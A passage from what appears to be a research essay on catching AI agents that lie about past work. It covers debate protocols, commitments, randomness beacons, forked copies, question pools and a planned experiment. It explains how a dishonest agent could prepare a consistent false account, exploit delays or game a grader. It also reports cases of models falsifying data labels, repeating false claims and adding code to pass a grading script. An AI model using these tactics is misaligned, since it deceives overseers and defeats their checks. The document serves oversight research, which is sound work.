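The three researchers who corrected that error joined Brown-Cohen to develop a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The first debater, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. If the second debater, Bob, shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob draws one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that claim.

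In one example, Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a statistical assumption. If fewer than half really do, at least a quarter of the papers she cites must not support it. Bob therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one of these by picking a cited paper at random. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single error could overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50, so he objects that the argument is too sensitive.

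This brings back the random spot check and adds a rule that prevents the liar from relying on a single hidden flaw. Alice may have prepared an answer about every paper, but preparation doesn't change how many of her answers are false.

Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false claim at each level, so his chance of doing so at all d levels is at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that chance is 1/64, and 191 debates would expose a lie with 95% probability. If each claim depended on 99 smaller ones, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better.

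The guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But the proof assumes the final human judgments are always right. If judges wrongly rejected 1% of true claims and one rejection were enough to lose, an honest Alice would survive all 191 debates only about 15% of the time.

A debater can also convey other things to the judge even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proposes an additional consistency check across rounds to reduce persistent bias.

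### Experiments with weaker judges

Debate between language models has had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that earlier experiments often gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and that debate helped less when the judge could see everything. They tested this harder case in May 2026, using 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

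A stronger model proposed and defended a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer. They scored each judge by averaging how well it recognized correct solutions and how well it recognized incorrect ones. They also examined some of the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution itself.

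| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in score with debate, in points | Judge checked the solution: consultancy | Judge checked the solution: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
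| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that benefited, debate helped mainly by lowering the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it. With only five pairs, the researchers can't fully separate these conditions from other differences in ability.

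Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and in preliminary runs with one model, letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy either. But the debaters chose their own positions, so none of them had to defend an answer they believed was false. Follow-up questions may still help against a prepared liar.

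Elasky and colleagues didn't test cross-examination of saved copies. The method that Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination, described earlier, used language models but had no competing debaters. Barnes and colleagues worked with people, who can't be copied, and report that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples. They had not yet tested the version with teams of two.

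## When the question is drawn and when it is asked

In cross-examination, a saved copy of a debater has to answer before anyone knows which claim the opponent will attack. Timing matters just as much when an overseer questions a single model, because the result depends on when the model's work and report become fixed, when the overseer draws the question, and when the model learns the question.

| Order of events | What a dishonest agent can do |
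|---|---|
| The agent learns the question before its work becomes fixed | Do only the work it will have to answer for |
| The work becomes fixed, and the overseer then draws a question and asks it at once | Use whatever it has already prepared |
| The work becomes fixed, time passes, and the overseer then draws and asks | Prepare for the questions it expects |
| The work becomes fixed, the agent learns the question, and time passes before it answers | Prepare for exactly that question |

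### Commit, challenge, response

Many cryptographic protocols enforce a safe order in three steps. The prover commits to its answers, the verifier issues a random challenge, and the prover responds by revealing only the answers the challenge calls for. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, explain one such protocol with locked boxes. It tests the same kind of claim as the earlier coloring game, but needs only one prover. For the four points joined by six lines, each round goes as follows:

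1. The prover colors the points, shuffles the names of the three colors at random, locks each point's color in its own box and gives the verifier the boxes without the keys.
2. The verifier draws one of the six lines at random.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that line, and the verifier checks that they contain different colors.

Three colors are not enough for these points, so at least one line fails the check, and the verifier draws a failing line with probability at least 1/6. The boxes make the second copy unnecessary, because the prover can't change a color after learning which line the verifier drew. A false claim has less than a 5% chance of passing 17 rounds, whereas the earlier game needed 35 rounds to get below 5%.

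Software can replace the boxes with a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint, so a prover who publishes the fingerprint can't later substitute another file. If the file contains only a color, the prover has to add a long random string before hashing it. Otherwise the verifier could hash all three colors and see which one matches.

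Goldreich and colleagues also describe a program that passes without any valid coloring. It guesses which line the verifier will draw, puts different colors in the boxes at the ends of that line and fills the other boxes with junk. If the guess is wrong, it discards the round and tries again. With six lines it needs about six attempts per round, and no efficient test can distinguish the rounds it keeps from those of an honest prover. The researchers use this program to prove that the protocol reveals nothing about the coloring. The draw has to follow the commitment because a prover who knows the line in advance can pass every time. For the same reason, a transcript of a successful review is not proof for anyone who can't confirm when the overseer made the draw.

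An overseer can often commit an agent to its work without cryptography, by copying the report, files and log to storage the agent can't write to. This stops the agent from changing its account, but the account may still be false.

### Proving that the draw was fair

Other people may need to trust the review too. A developer whose agent failed might suspect that the overseer read the report and then looked for a question the agent couldn't answer. If the agent passed, a regulator might suspect that the overseer chose easy questions.

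One remedy is a sealed schedule. Before the agent starts, the overseer writes down its questions, adds a random string and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. After the review, it publishes the questions and the string so that anyone can check them against the fingerprint. A match proves that the overseer chose the questions before it saw the report, but not that it chose them at random or kept them secret. Because the questions are drawn before the work begins, the schedule is safe only if the agent can neither read nor guess it.

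Public randomness allows the overseer to fix the procedure early and make the draw late. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a beacon that publishes a signed, time-stamped random number about once a minute. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists among its goals that auditors can't bias a selection and the people they audit can't know it in advance. NIST's *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, a draft from 2019, gives a procedure for choosing polling places to audit. An overseer could use it to choose six of the 200 tests:

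1. Write a program that turns a random number into six test numbers, and a statement that identifies the program, the list of tests and the future beacon number to use.
2. Publish the fingerprint H of the program and statement.
3. Once the agent's work is fixed and the chosen beacon number R has appeared, compute the seed as hash(H, R).
4. Run the program on the seed and ask about the tests it selects.

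Because H is part of the seed, changing any detail of the plan would change the selection. The overseer also has to specify in advance which beacon number to use. Otherwise, an overseer who wanted the agent to pass could try successive numbers until one selected six tests that miss all 80 gaps. A random set of six does so 4.4% of the time, so the search would take about 23 minutes on average. When nobody has published the plan beforehand, NIST recommends using the number issued at noon, which leaves less room for such a search.

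The plan must also cover beacon outages. A US government shutdown interrupted the beacon for about a month from December 26, 2018. An overseer free to pick a replacement number could have regained control over which question was drawn.

An agent with internet access can read the beacon as soon as the overseer can. If the overseer can't ask the questions immediately, it can include a secret string in the sealed plan and hash that string with the beacon number, so that the agent can't work out the selection. The overseer can't influence the selection either, because it fixed the secret before the beacon number existed and can reveal it after the review.

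Colorado uses the same order to audit elections. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), counties that compare paper ballots with electronic records must upload the hashed records by 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public roll a ten-sided die to produce a random number of at least 20 digits, which determines the ballots to check. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes a public meeting at which officials produced such a number with 20 dice.

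To prevent counties from altering ballots in the three days between the upload and the draw, the rule requires them to keep the paper ballots in sealed containers and document who has handled them, and the auditors check the seals. An overseer likewise has to protect the agent's report and the log. A hash of the report would not help if the agent could add a missing log entry after learning the question.

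The overseer should also decide in advance how much each check will count. In Zhang and colleagues' scoring system, the overseer must set the bound q before the model responds. Otherwise it could give extra weight to checks it already knew the model had passed.

### What happens during a delay

A delay can help either side, depending on what the agent keeps and whether it can work in the meantime.

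| During the delay | Dishonest agent | Honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its notes and can work | Can extend its false account | Can index its results |
| The overseer pauses it and later restores its exact state | Gains nothing from the delay | Loses nothing |
| It loses part of its context | May lose details of its false account | May forget what it did |

The first row describes idle-time compute. To prevent it, the overseer can save the agent's complete state when the report arrives and restore it just before asking. Even if the overseer asks a week later, the model is then in the same position as if no time had passed. The saved state has to include files, stored memories and any programs the agent left running. If the overseer restores the model but leaves a notes file that another process updated during the week, the model can still benefit from the delay.

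Restoring a state doesn't undo preparation that the agent finished before the save. The overseer could also delete earlier notes, but that would remove an honest agent's index too. It is safer to save the state as soon as the work ends, before the agent has any idle time.

A delay helps the overseer if the agent is paused. The overseer can wait for a cloud provider's invoice, a number from a randomness beacon or an expert's advice, and then ask a question it couldn't have written when the report arrived.

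Losing context creates a different problem. Suppose an honest agent fails 1% of checks when it has its detailed record, but 10% after a summary has replaced it. Its chance of passing six checks falls from 94% to 53%. A dishonest agent gains a believable excuse, since "I no longer have that output" may now be true. The summary may also contain the claim that all 200 tests ran, and a model continuing from the summary could repeat that claim in good faith.

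### One question per copy

In a single long interview, the model can fit each answer to the ones before it. Suppose the agent that skipped 80 tests has claimed that the run took 600 seconds but hasn't decided how long each half took. The overseer asks about tests 1 to 100, and the agent makes up a figure of 280 seconds. When the overseer then asks about tests 101 to 200, the agent subtracts 280 from 600 and answers 320.

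Forking prevents that adjustment. The overseer restarts several copies from one saved state and gives each copy a single question, without telling it what the others were asked. The copy that receives the question about the second half hasn't seen the figure of 280. If it improvises 290 seconds, the halves add up to 570 seconds, and the overseer has found a contradiction.

| | One long interview | Forked copies |
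|---|---|---|
| What the model knows when it answers | All earlier questions and answers | Only its own question and the saved context |
| An improvised story | Can stay consistent | May produce contradictions |
| A finished false account | Stays consistent | Stays consistent |
| Follow-up questions | The model can see where they are heading | The overseer can put them to a new copy |

An agent that settled on 3 seconds per test before the save would give 300 seconds for each half, however many copies the overseer made. Forking therefore tests whether an account was complete at the time of the save, not whether it is true. Copies may also improvise the same answer because they share their weights, as the coordination games showed.

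The overseer can still use one copy's answer to choose the next copy's question. For example, if the first copy mentions a warning in test 17, the overseer can ask a second copy which tests printed warnings, without revealing that test 17 has come up. Forking also takes fairly little extra compute, because the copies can share the key-value cache for the saved context and each processes only its own question and answer.

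Honest copies also sometimes disagree by accident. Asking several copies the same question can help distinguish a rare mistake from a detail the model never settled.

Forking adds much less when the overseer can compare every answer with a trustworthy log. If the overseer randomly asks for a test that never ran, the model will fail the check whether or not it remembers the earlier questions, and Zhang and colleagues' guarantee already covers models that adapt.

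### Fresh detail and stored answers

An overseer can make stored answers less useful by adding a random detail to each question at the last moment. For example, it could ask for the combined running time of three tests chosen at random from 200, which allows 1,313,400 possible sets. A table of 150,000 answers, the number Park and colleagues generated, would cover at most 11% of them. With five tests per question, coverage would fall to about 0.006%.

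Cryptographers have studied the same problem in attacks on passwords. A computer system typically stores a password's hash, and an attacker who steals the hash wants to find the password. If there are N possible passwords, the attacker can either try them all, which takes up to N steps, or prepare a table of N hashes and look up the stolen one.

In 1980, the cryptographer Martin Hellman found a compromise between the two. The attacker applies the hash function over and over to form long chains, converting each result into another candidate password, and stores only the two ends of each chain. Given a stolen hash, the attacker continues the chain from there until it reaches a stored end, then goes back to the start of that chain to recover the password. After about N steps of preparation, the memory M and the time T per attack satisfy roughly

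M² × T = N²

If there are a trillion possible passwords, storing 100 million entries cuts the attack from as many as a trillion steps to about 100 million. Preparation can therefore be very effective even without storing every answer.

Salting defends against this by hashing each password together with a random string called the salt. Early Unix systems used 4,096 possible salts, so a complete table had to be 4,096 times as large. The salt can be public once the attack begins, because it only has to be unpredictable while the attacker is preparing. The same is true of a random detail used by an overseer.

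Cryptographers have since proved limits on what any preparation can achieve, even if the attacker has unlimited time for it. Dodis, Guo and Katz (2017), in *Fixing Cracks in the Concrete*, considered an attacker who wants to find two inputs with the same salted hash. The attacker can store S bits of advice of any kind before learning the salt, and can compute T hashes afterward. For an ideal hash function with K possible salts and N possible outputs, the chance of success is at most roughly

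S/K + T²/N

Preparation contributes only the first term, which becomes negligible when there are far more salts than bits of advice. The second term is what an unprepared attacker could achieve.

The same reasoning explains why fresh detail defeats an answer table but doesn't defeat one false account that the agent can derive answers from. Hash functions scramble their inputs, so knowing the answer for one salt doesn't help the agent find the answer for another. Answers about a test run, however, follow simple rules. If the agent claims that every test took 3 seconds, it can say that any three tests took 9 seconds in total, even if it has never seen that combination. Fresh detail still forces the agent to work out its answer after hearing the question, but here that takes only one multiplication.

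As with the earlier question about warnings, asking about a random detail is more useful when the answer can't be worked out from the account and the overseer has the real output to compare it with. The overseer could also have the agent rerun a randomly chosen test with new input, but a correct result would show only that the agent can run the test now.

### Limits on computation at answer time

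If fresh detail forces a model to compute, a small answering budget b limits how much it can compute. In principle, this should make lying harder for a model whose answer has to fit a long list of earlier claims. It does little against the agent that skipped 80 tests, because that agent's answers take almost no computation.

A tight limit also makes preparation more valuable. Lin and colleagues compared a model using prepared notes with one that made several quick attempts from scratch, and counted the unprepared model as right if any attempt was right. The model with notes still did better when both used the same number of tokens at answer time. An overseer who allows idle time and then demands a quick answer may therefore favor a dishonest agent that prepared over an honest one that didn't.

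The limit can also cause false alarms because an honest agent may need to search its context or count entries before it can identify the 143rd test it ran. Forbidding written reasoning would save tokens, but it would also remove text that might have let the overseer see the model working out a lie.

Where a limit makes sense, the overseer should set it before asking the question and measure it in tokens, because response times also depend on hardware and demand. Zhang and colleagues' protocol sets a maximum message length in advance and rejects the claim if the model's message exceeds it. This stops the model from obscuring a simple check with a long reply, but an honest model also has to know the limit.

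### Reusing a question pool

Random draws from a fixed pool become less surprising as more of the pool is used. Suppose an overseer has 500 questions and draws six different ones for each review. After 100 reviews it has used about 70% of the pool, and after 250 about 95%. If developers train later models on the transcripts, those models can learn the questions and how often each one comes up.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems used to compare models, have the same weakness. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), a team led by researchers at Scale AI wrote new problems to match the style and difficulty of a popular public benchmark. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. The models most likely to reproduce the public problems word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorized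 the benchmark. Many leading models showed little or no drop, so exposure to a pool of questions doesn't always inflate results.

Organizers can slow this process by writing new questions and keeping the answers secret. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research-level mathematics, posted encrypted answers to its first ten questions and announced when it would release them. Nature reported in June 2026 that the project's second batch also used problems absent from the models' training data. Such questions are much less useful once the answers are public, so the organizers have to keep writing more.

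Training can also teach a model something more general than the answers in a pool. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether models act on what they believe a grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

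Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, versions from later in training also tended to side more with the grader, though by varying amounts. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an example, a model found a grading script in its working folder and added unrelated code because the script checked for it. An agent that can read its overseer's question list is likely to behave similarly.

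The experiment didn't involve questions about past work, but it identifies a risk in rewarding good answers during training. A model could learn to tell the questioner whatever earns the reward, which would match the truth only where the grader can check it. Adding more questions to the pool makes memorization harder but may not remove this strategy. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets the same reward as one that does what its developers intended. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. That is a hypothesis about training in general, and nobody has shown that larger question pools have this effect.

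A model may also recognize the style of a familiar pool of questions and realize it is being tested. OpenAI notes on its alignment research site that this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests. An overseer can reduce this problem by drawing some questions from ordinary work, such as a developer's real questions about a test run.

Keeping part of the pool out of training also lets the overseer compare the model's performance on training questions with its performance on held-out questions of similar difficulty. If the model does much better on the training questions, it has probably learned those particular questions. A model that has learned to please questioners in general might do equally well on both sets, so the overseer also needs questions whose true answers it can check without the model having reason to expect this.

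## An experiment on random and delayed questions

No published study up to early December 2026 appears to have varied preparation time, predictability or delay while a language model defended a false account. Some studies come close. Lin and colleagues varied preparation and measured predictability, but only gave their models mathematics and programming tasks. Vaugrante and colleagues put an unrelated task between a lie and the follow-up question, but had no comparison group that answered immediately. *Telling FIBS* includes follow-ups after one to three unrelated questions, but uses them to train probes, not to test delay.

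Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) did vary thinking time in *Think Before You Lie*. Their models chose between an honest and a deceptive option in dilemmas where being honest would lose them something, such as a raise if they admitted that a teammate had done the work. The models chose honesty more often when they had to reason first, and the rate generally rose with longer reasoning, up to 64 sentences. Nobody questioned them about their choices afterwards. *LH-Deception* reports a correlation of 0.72 between interaction length and deception, but the researchers didn't set the length.

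An experiment that fills this gap could take most of its parts from published work. Nobody has run it, so the rates used to plan it are assumptions.

### The procedure

The agent that skipped 80 tests can serve as one of the cases.

1. Researchers write case files, each describing a finished job, such as the run in which only 120 of 200 tests took place. A log of the job sits in storage that the model can't write to.
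2. The model reads each file in two separate runs. In the honest arm, it has to report the job accurately. In the false arm, the researchers assign it one false fact to defend, such as that all 200 tests ran. It writes a short report in both arms, and the researchers lock the report.
3. The model may write notes for the coming questions, with a budget of 0, 2,000 or 20,000 tokens. It knows that questions will come but not which ones.
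4. The researchers save the model's state and draw ten questions about the case, either all predictable or all unpredictable.
5. They ask the questions at once, after a delay with the notes kept, or after a delay with the notes removed.
6. They put all ten questions to one copy in a single interview, or put each question to a separate forked copy.
7. Software compares the answers with the log, and graders who see only the report and the answers look for contradictions among them.

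Hu and colleagues offer a good template for the case files. Each of their 200 scenarios has a sheet of numbered facts about fictional people, organizations and dates, so a correct answer has to come from the sheet and not from the model's training. Researchers can then work out in advance the answer to each question that follows from the log and the one that follows from the false fact, such as 360 and 600 seconds for the total running time. A few questions, such as how many tests the suite contains, should have the same answer either way, to show whether the model can recall the file at all.

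The delay needs to include text, because a model that processes no tokens doesn't change. The researchers could insert the same 5,000 tokens of unrelated text in every delayed run. They should supply this text themselves, since anything the model wrote during the delay could repeat its notes. When they remove the notes, they also need to rebuild the key-value cache without them. If they only deleted the words, the cached entries for the unrelated text would still carry information from the notes that came before it.

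Once the notes are fully removed, a standard model has the same input as one that had a budget of zero and the same delay, so the two should perform equally well. For a standard model, this condition is mainly a check that the experiment is set up correctly. It could produce a finding if the agent has other kinds of memory, because a difference in performance would reveal preparation stored outside the notes.

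A model with a budget of zero can't write notes, but it could still prepare in its internal state. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than its predecessors could. With strong models, the zero condition may therefore include some preparation that nobody can read.

### Scoring predictability

Researchers can compute Lin and colleagues' log-probability score without asking the tested model anything, but the score depends on a question's wording as well as its topic. If every token has a probability of 1/2, the probability of a 10-token question is about 1 in 1,000, and that of a 20-token version of the same question is about 1 in a million. Unusual names also lower the score. Dividing the score by the number of tokens and averaging over several paraphrases reduces both problems.

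Alternatively, the researchers could ask a forked copy of the tested model to list 20 questions it expects, much as Hu and colleagues' assistant lists likely needs. A grader could decide whether each real question has the same meaning as one on the list. The researchers would then discard the copy, because writing the list is a form of preparation.

| Question | Probable log probability | On the model's own list? |
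|---|---|---|
| How long did the whole run take? | High | Probably |
| From first test to last, how many seconds went by? | Low | Probably, in other words |
| Is there anything you would like to add? | High | Probably not |
| Which tests printed a warning? | Low | Probably not |

The list is based on meaning and fits the particular model, but its length is arbitrary. A model asked for 20 questions leaves out the 21st, even if it has prepared an answer to it. More seriously, the two arms may produce different lists. A model with a lie to defend might expect more questions about the false fact, so the same question could count as predictable in one arm and unpredictable in the other. Researchers can avoid this by collecting lists from both arms and calling a question predictable only if it appears on most lists in each arm, and unpredictable only if it appears on almost none in either.

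The main comparison is safest if it uses only questions on which the two scores agree. The remaining questions can show which score better predicts how much preparation helps. Hu and colleagues' scenarios suggest an independent check. Their designers labeled which needs become predictable once the user has raised certain earlier ones, and the assistant never saw these labels.

The two sets of questions must also be equally difficult, unlike those in Lin and colleagues' experiment. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* controls for difficulty by pairing questions that have the same structure and number of elements. The researchers could pair "How many tests failed?" with "How many tests printed a warning?", since both require counting entries in the same list and the false fact affects both. They would then try each pair on honest models without notes, using separate case files, and keep the pairs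 in which the models answer both questions about equally accurately.

### What to measure

The main measure is contradiction between answers. For each set of ten questions, graders find the smallest number of answers they must set aside so that the rest agree with each other and with the report. For example, if the model's times for the two halves of the run don't add up to the reported total, graders need to set aside only one answer. The same rule applies to both interviews and forked copies.

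A model that defends its false fact perfectly will contradict the log whenever that fact matters, so software should record whether each answer fits the log, the false account or neither. For example, a model that gives a total of 360 seconds, which matches the log, has abandoned the lie. A model that gives 600 has maintained it, and one that gives 500 has done neither.

A model can avoid contradicting itself by refusing or evading questions. In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) put language models playing invented people through 50-question interviews. One group of these models had a non-contradiction rate of 96%, but only because it gave a substantive reply in just 20% of turns. *PICon* combines the two rates into one score so that evasive models can't do well. The experiment should measure them separately, since an overseer would treat an evasive agent differently from a contradictory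 one.

The number of tokens a model uses to answer may show how much work a lie takes. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who doesn't care what is true. Truthful answers took 10% fewer reasoning tokens than lies in Gemma-4-e4b, 51% fewer in GPT-OSS-120B and 68% fewer in Qwen-3.5-9b. Researchers can often get this count even when a company hides the reasoning.

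But the indifferent role also took more tokens than truth-telling in all three models, and more than lying in Qwen. Morales and colleagues had expected the opposite, because someone who ignores the truth has nothing to suppress. They acknowledge that the models may have spent the extra tokens working out what an unusual role required. The honest arm therefore needs an instruction as long and detailed as the false arm's, such as an instruction to report one true fact correctly.

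The last measure estimates coverage as the share of questions found in the notes. A grader who sees only the notes and the question records whether the answer is there word for word, follows from something in the notes, or is missing. This helps distinguish an answer table from a single false account, which the answers alone may not do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the extreme case of a model that is only a huge table of stored responses. Its behavior could look like strategic deception even though it does no reasoning when it answers.

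### Why the main result is a difference of differences

Unexpected questions may be harder for honest models too, as they were for honest students in Parkhouse and Ormerod's interviews. Matching the questions for difficulty reduces this problem but can't remove it, because an honest model also benefits from notes that anticipate a question. The result that matters is how much more surprise affects the false arm than the honest arm:

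D = (false arm, unpredictable − false arm, predictable) − (honest arm, unpredictable − honest arm, predictable)

Suppose unpredictable questions raise the contradiction rate from 20% to 30% in the false arm but leave it at 5% in the honest arm. D is then 10 percentage points. If the rate in the honest arm also rises, from 5% to 15%, D is zero. Researchers who studied only the false arm would see the same 10-point rise in both cases, and in the second they might wrongly recommend unpredictable questions as a way to catch lies.

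A positive D doesn't guarantee that unpredictable questions help an overseer. With predictable questions, contradictions are four times as common in the false arm as in the honest arm (20% against 5%). With unpredictable questions, the false arm's rate is 30%, which is six times the honest rate if that stays at 5%, but only three times if it rises to 10%. In the second case D is still positive, at 5 points, but each contradiction is weaker evidence of a lie than it was with predictable questions. The researchers should report the ratios as well as D.

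### How many questions the experiment needs

The main comparison has four cells: honest and false arms, each with predictable and unpredictable questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent questions per cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells) / D²

where p is the contradiction rate in a cell. With rates of 20%, 30%, 5% and 5%, the sum is 0.16 + 0.21 + 0.0475 + 0.0475 = 0.465. Dividing by 0.1² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 365 questions per cell.

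Questions about the same case aren't independent, because a model that misreads a file may get several answers wrong. If each case supplies ten questions and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the number of questions needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 690 questions from 69 cases. This overestimates the number needed if the predictable and unpredictable questions start from the same saved state, because differences between cases then partly cancel. If results are as strongly correlated between the two kinds of question as within each kind, about 330 per cell would be enough.

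| Planning assumption | Independent questions per cell | Ten per case, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| False arm rises from 20% to 30%, honest arm stays at 5% | 365 | 690 |
| The same, but graders miss 10% of contradictions and wrongly report one in 5% of consistent answers | 600 | 1,140 |
| False arm rises only from 5% to 10%, honest arm stays at 5% | 730 | 1,390 |
| Test of whether D grows with preparation | 770 | 1,460 |

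The last row assumes that without notes the false arm contradicts itself on 30% of both kinds of question, and that 20,000 tokens of notes reduce this to 20%, but only for predictable questions. This row needs eight cells instead of four.

Kim and colleagues interviewed 63 real people about their own lives and found an average non-contradiction rate of 94%, so the assumed honest rate of about 5% is plausible. The 20% assumed for the false arm may be too high. Five groups of invented people, all simulated with Gemini 3 Flash, had average contradiction rates between 2% and 12%, although they dodged more questions than the real people did. The comparison is loose because the invented people had whole profiles to work from and no log to contradict. A pilot run would give better figures before the full experiment.

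Crossing every condition would produce 72 cells. Eight are duplicates, because a model with a budget of zero has no notes to keep or remove. The other 64 would require about 44,000 questions at 690 per cell, while a single comparison would require fewer than 2,800. It makes sense to name one comparison in advance as the main test, for example with 20,000 tokens of notes, questions asked without delay and forked copies. The full design contains 16 versions of that comparison, and testing each at the 5% level would produce 0.8 apparent effects on average even if surprise had no effect in any of them.

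### What the results would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable questions raise contradictions only in the false arm | Surprise exposes details that the false account left open |
| They raise contradictions equally in both arms | Surprise makes questions harder and says little about honesty |
| Few contradictions between answers in the false arm, but many with the log | The model derives its answers from a single false account |
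| More notes reduce contradictions only on predictable questions | The notes work mainly as an answer table |
| More notes reduce contradictions on both kinds of question | The notes contain a fuller account that answers new questions too |
| Removing notes hurts the false arm more than the honest arm | The false account depended on its notes more than the true one did |
| Forked copies contradict each other more than one interview contradicts itself | The model improvises and fits later answers to earlier ones |

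If more notes helped on both kinds of question and the answers contradicted only the log, an overseer would gain little from surprise and should put the effort into checking the outside record instead. The share of questions found in the notes would help confirm this, because a model with a full account should answer consistently even when its notes contain no ready-made answer.

A result near zero would need careful wording. With 690 questions per cell and the planned rates, the 95% margin of error for D is about plus or minus 7 points. If the estimate were zero, a 10-point effect would be unlikely, but a 5-point effect would still be plausible.

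The effect of forking also depends on how stable honest answers are. Kim and colleagues asked the same basic questions about age, work and family again in a new session, and the share of matching answers ranged from 31% to 92% across eight groups of invented people. Removing the randomness from the models' word choice and shuffling the questions didn't consistently raise that share. The researchers running the experiment would need honest copies to agree much more often than that before treating disagreement between copies as a sign of lying.

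### Instructed lies and real ones

The model in the false arm lies because researchers told it to, and a model that lies for its own reasons may prepare differently. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) measured how well lie detectors carry over from instructed lies to lies by models trained to hide something. Three detectors that didn't read the model's reasoning had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told the models to lie. This fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65 on the trained models. *Telling FIBS* later reported that better probes work well on such models. The drop still shows that the two kinds of lie can look different inside a model, and the models' answers under questioning might differ too.

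An instructed model may not be lying. Cooney and colleagues note that role-play can lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing people with beliefs contrary to fact, such as conspiracy theorists, and found that many of the eight lie-detection probes they tested failed. A third arm could help by including the false fact in the case file as an ordinary error, so that the model would believe all 200 tests ran. If the model contradicted itself as often in this arm as in the false arm, the contradictions would come from reasoning with a wrong fact and not from lying.

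Spontaneous lies would be better evidence, but they can be too rare to study. OpenAI's system card describes tests by Apollo Research in which GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, finding 69 cases would take about 40,000 runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, so about 190 runs would be enough. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Runs like these could be used for a small second experiment on spontaneous lies.

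The 13 models that Cooney and colleagues trained are a compromise. One believes that the user is a woman but denies having any information about the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine forms, and in its reasoning it attributes them to the user's gender. Researchers can therefore confirm the belief without asking about it directly. Cooney and colleagues trained these models because they found little evidence that most existing ones held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

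With 20,000 tokens to think, many models in the false arm might also decide to confess. Yuan and colleagues found that rewording a dilemma or running it again reversed many more deceptive choices than honest ones. Because a confession contradicts the report, a grader could mistake increased honesty for a failed lie. The experiment should count confessions separately and keep every run in its assigned arm, because the models that continue lying after long preparation may be unusually good at it. Reading the notes may not identify those models in time. When another model read only the reasoning, it predicted honest choices with about 97% accuracy and deceptive ones with about 53%, no better than chance.

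### Models that recognize the test

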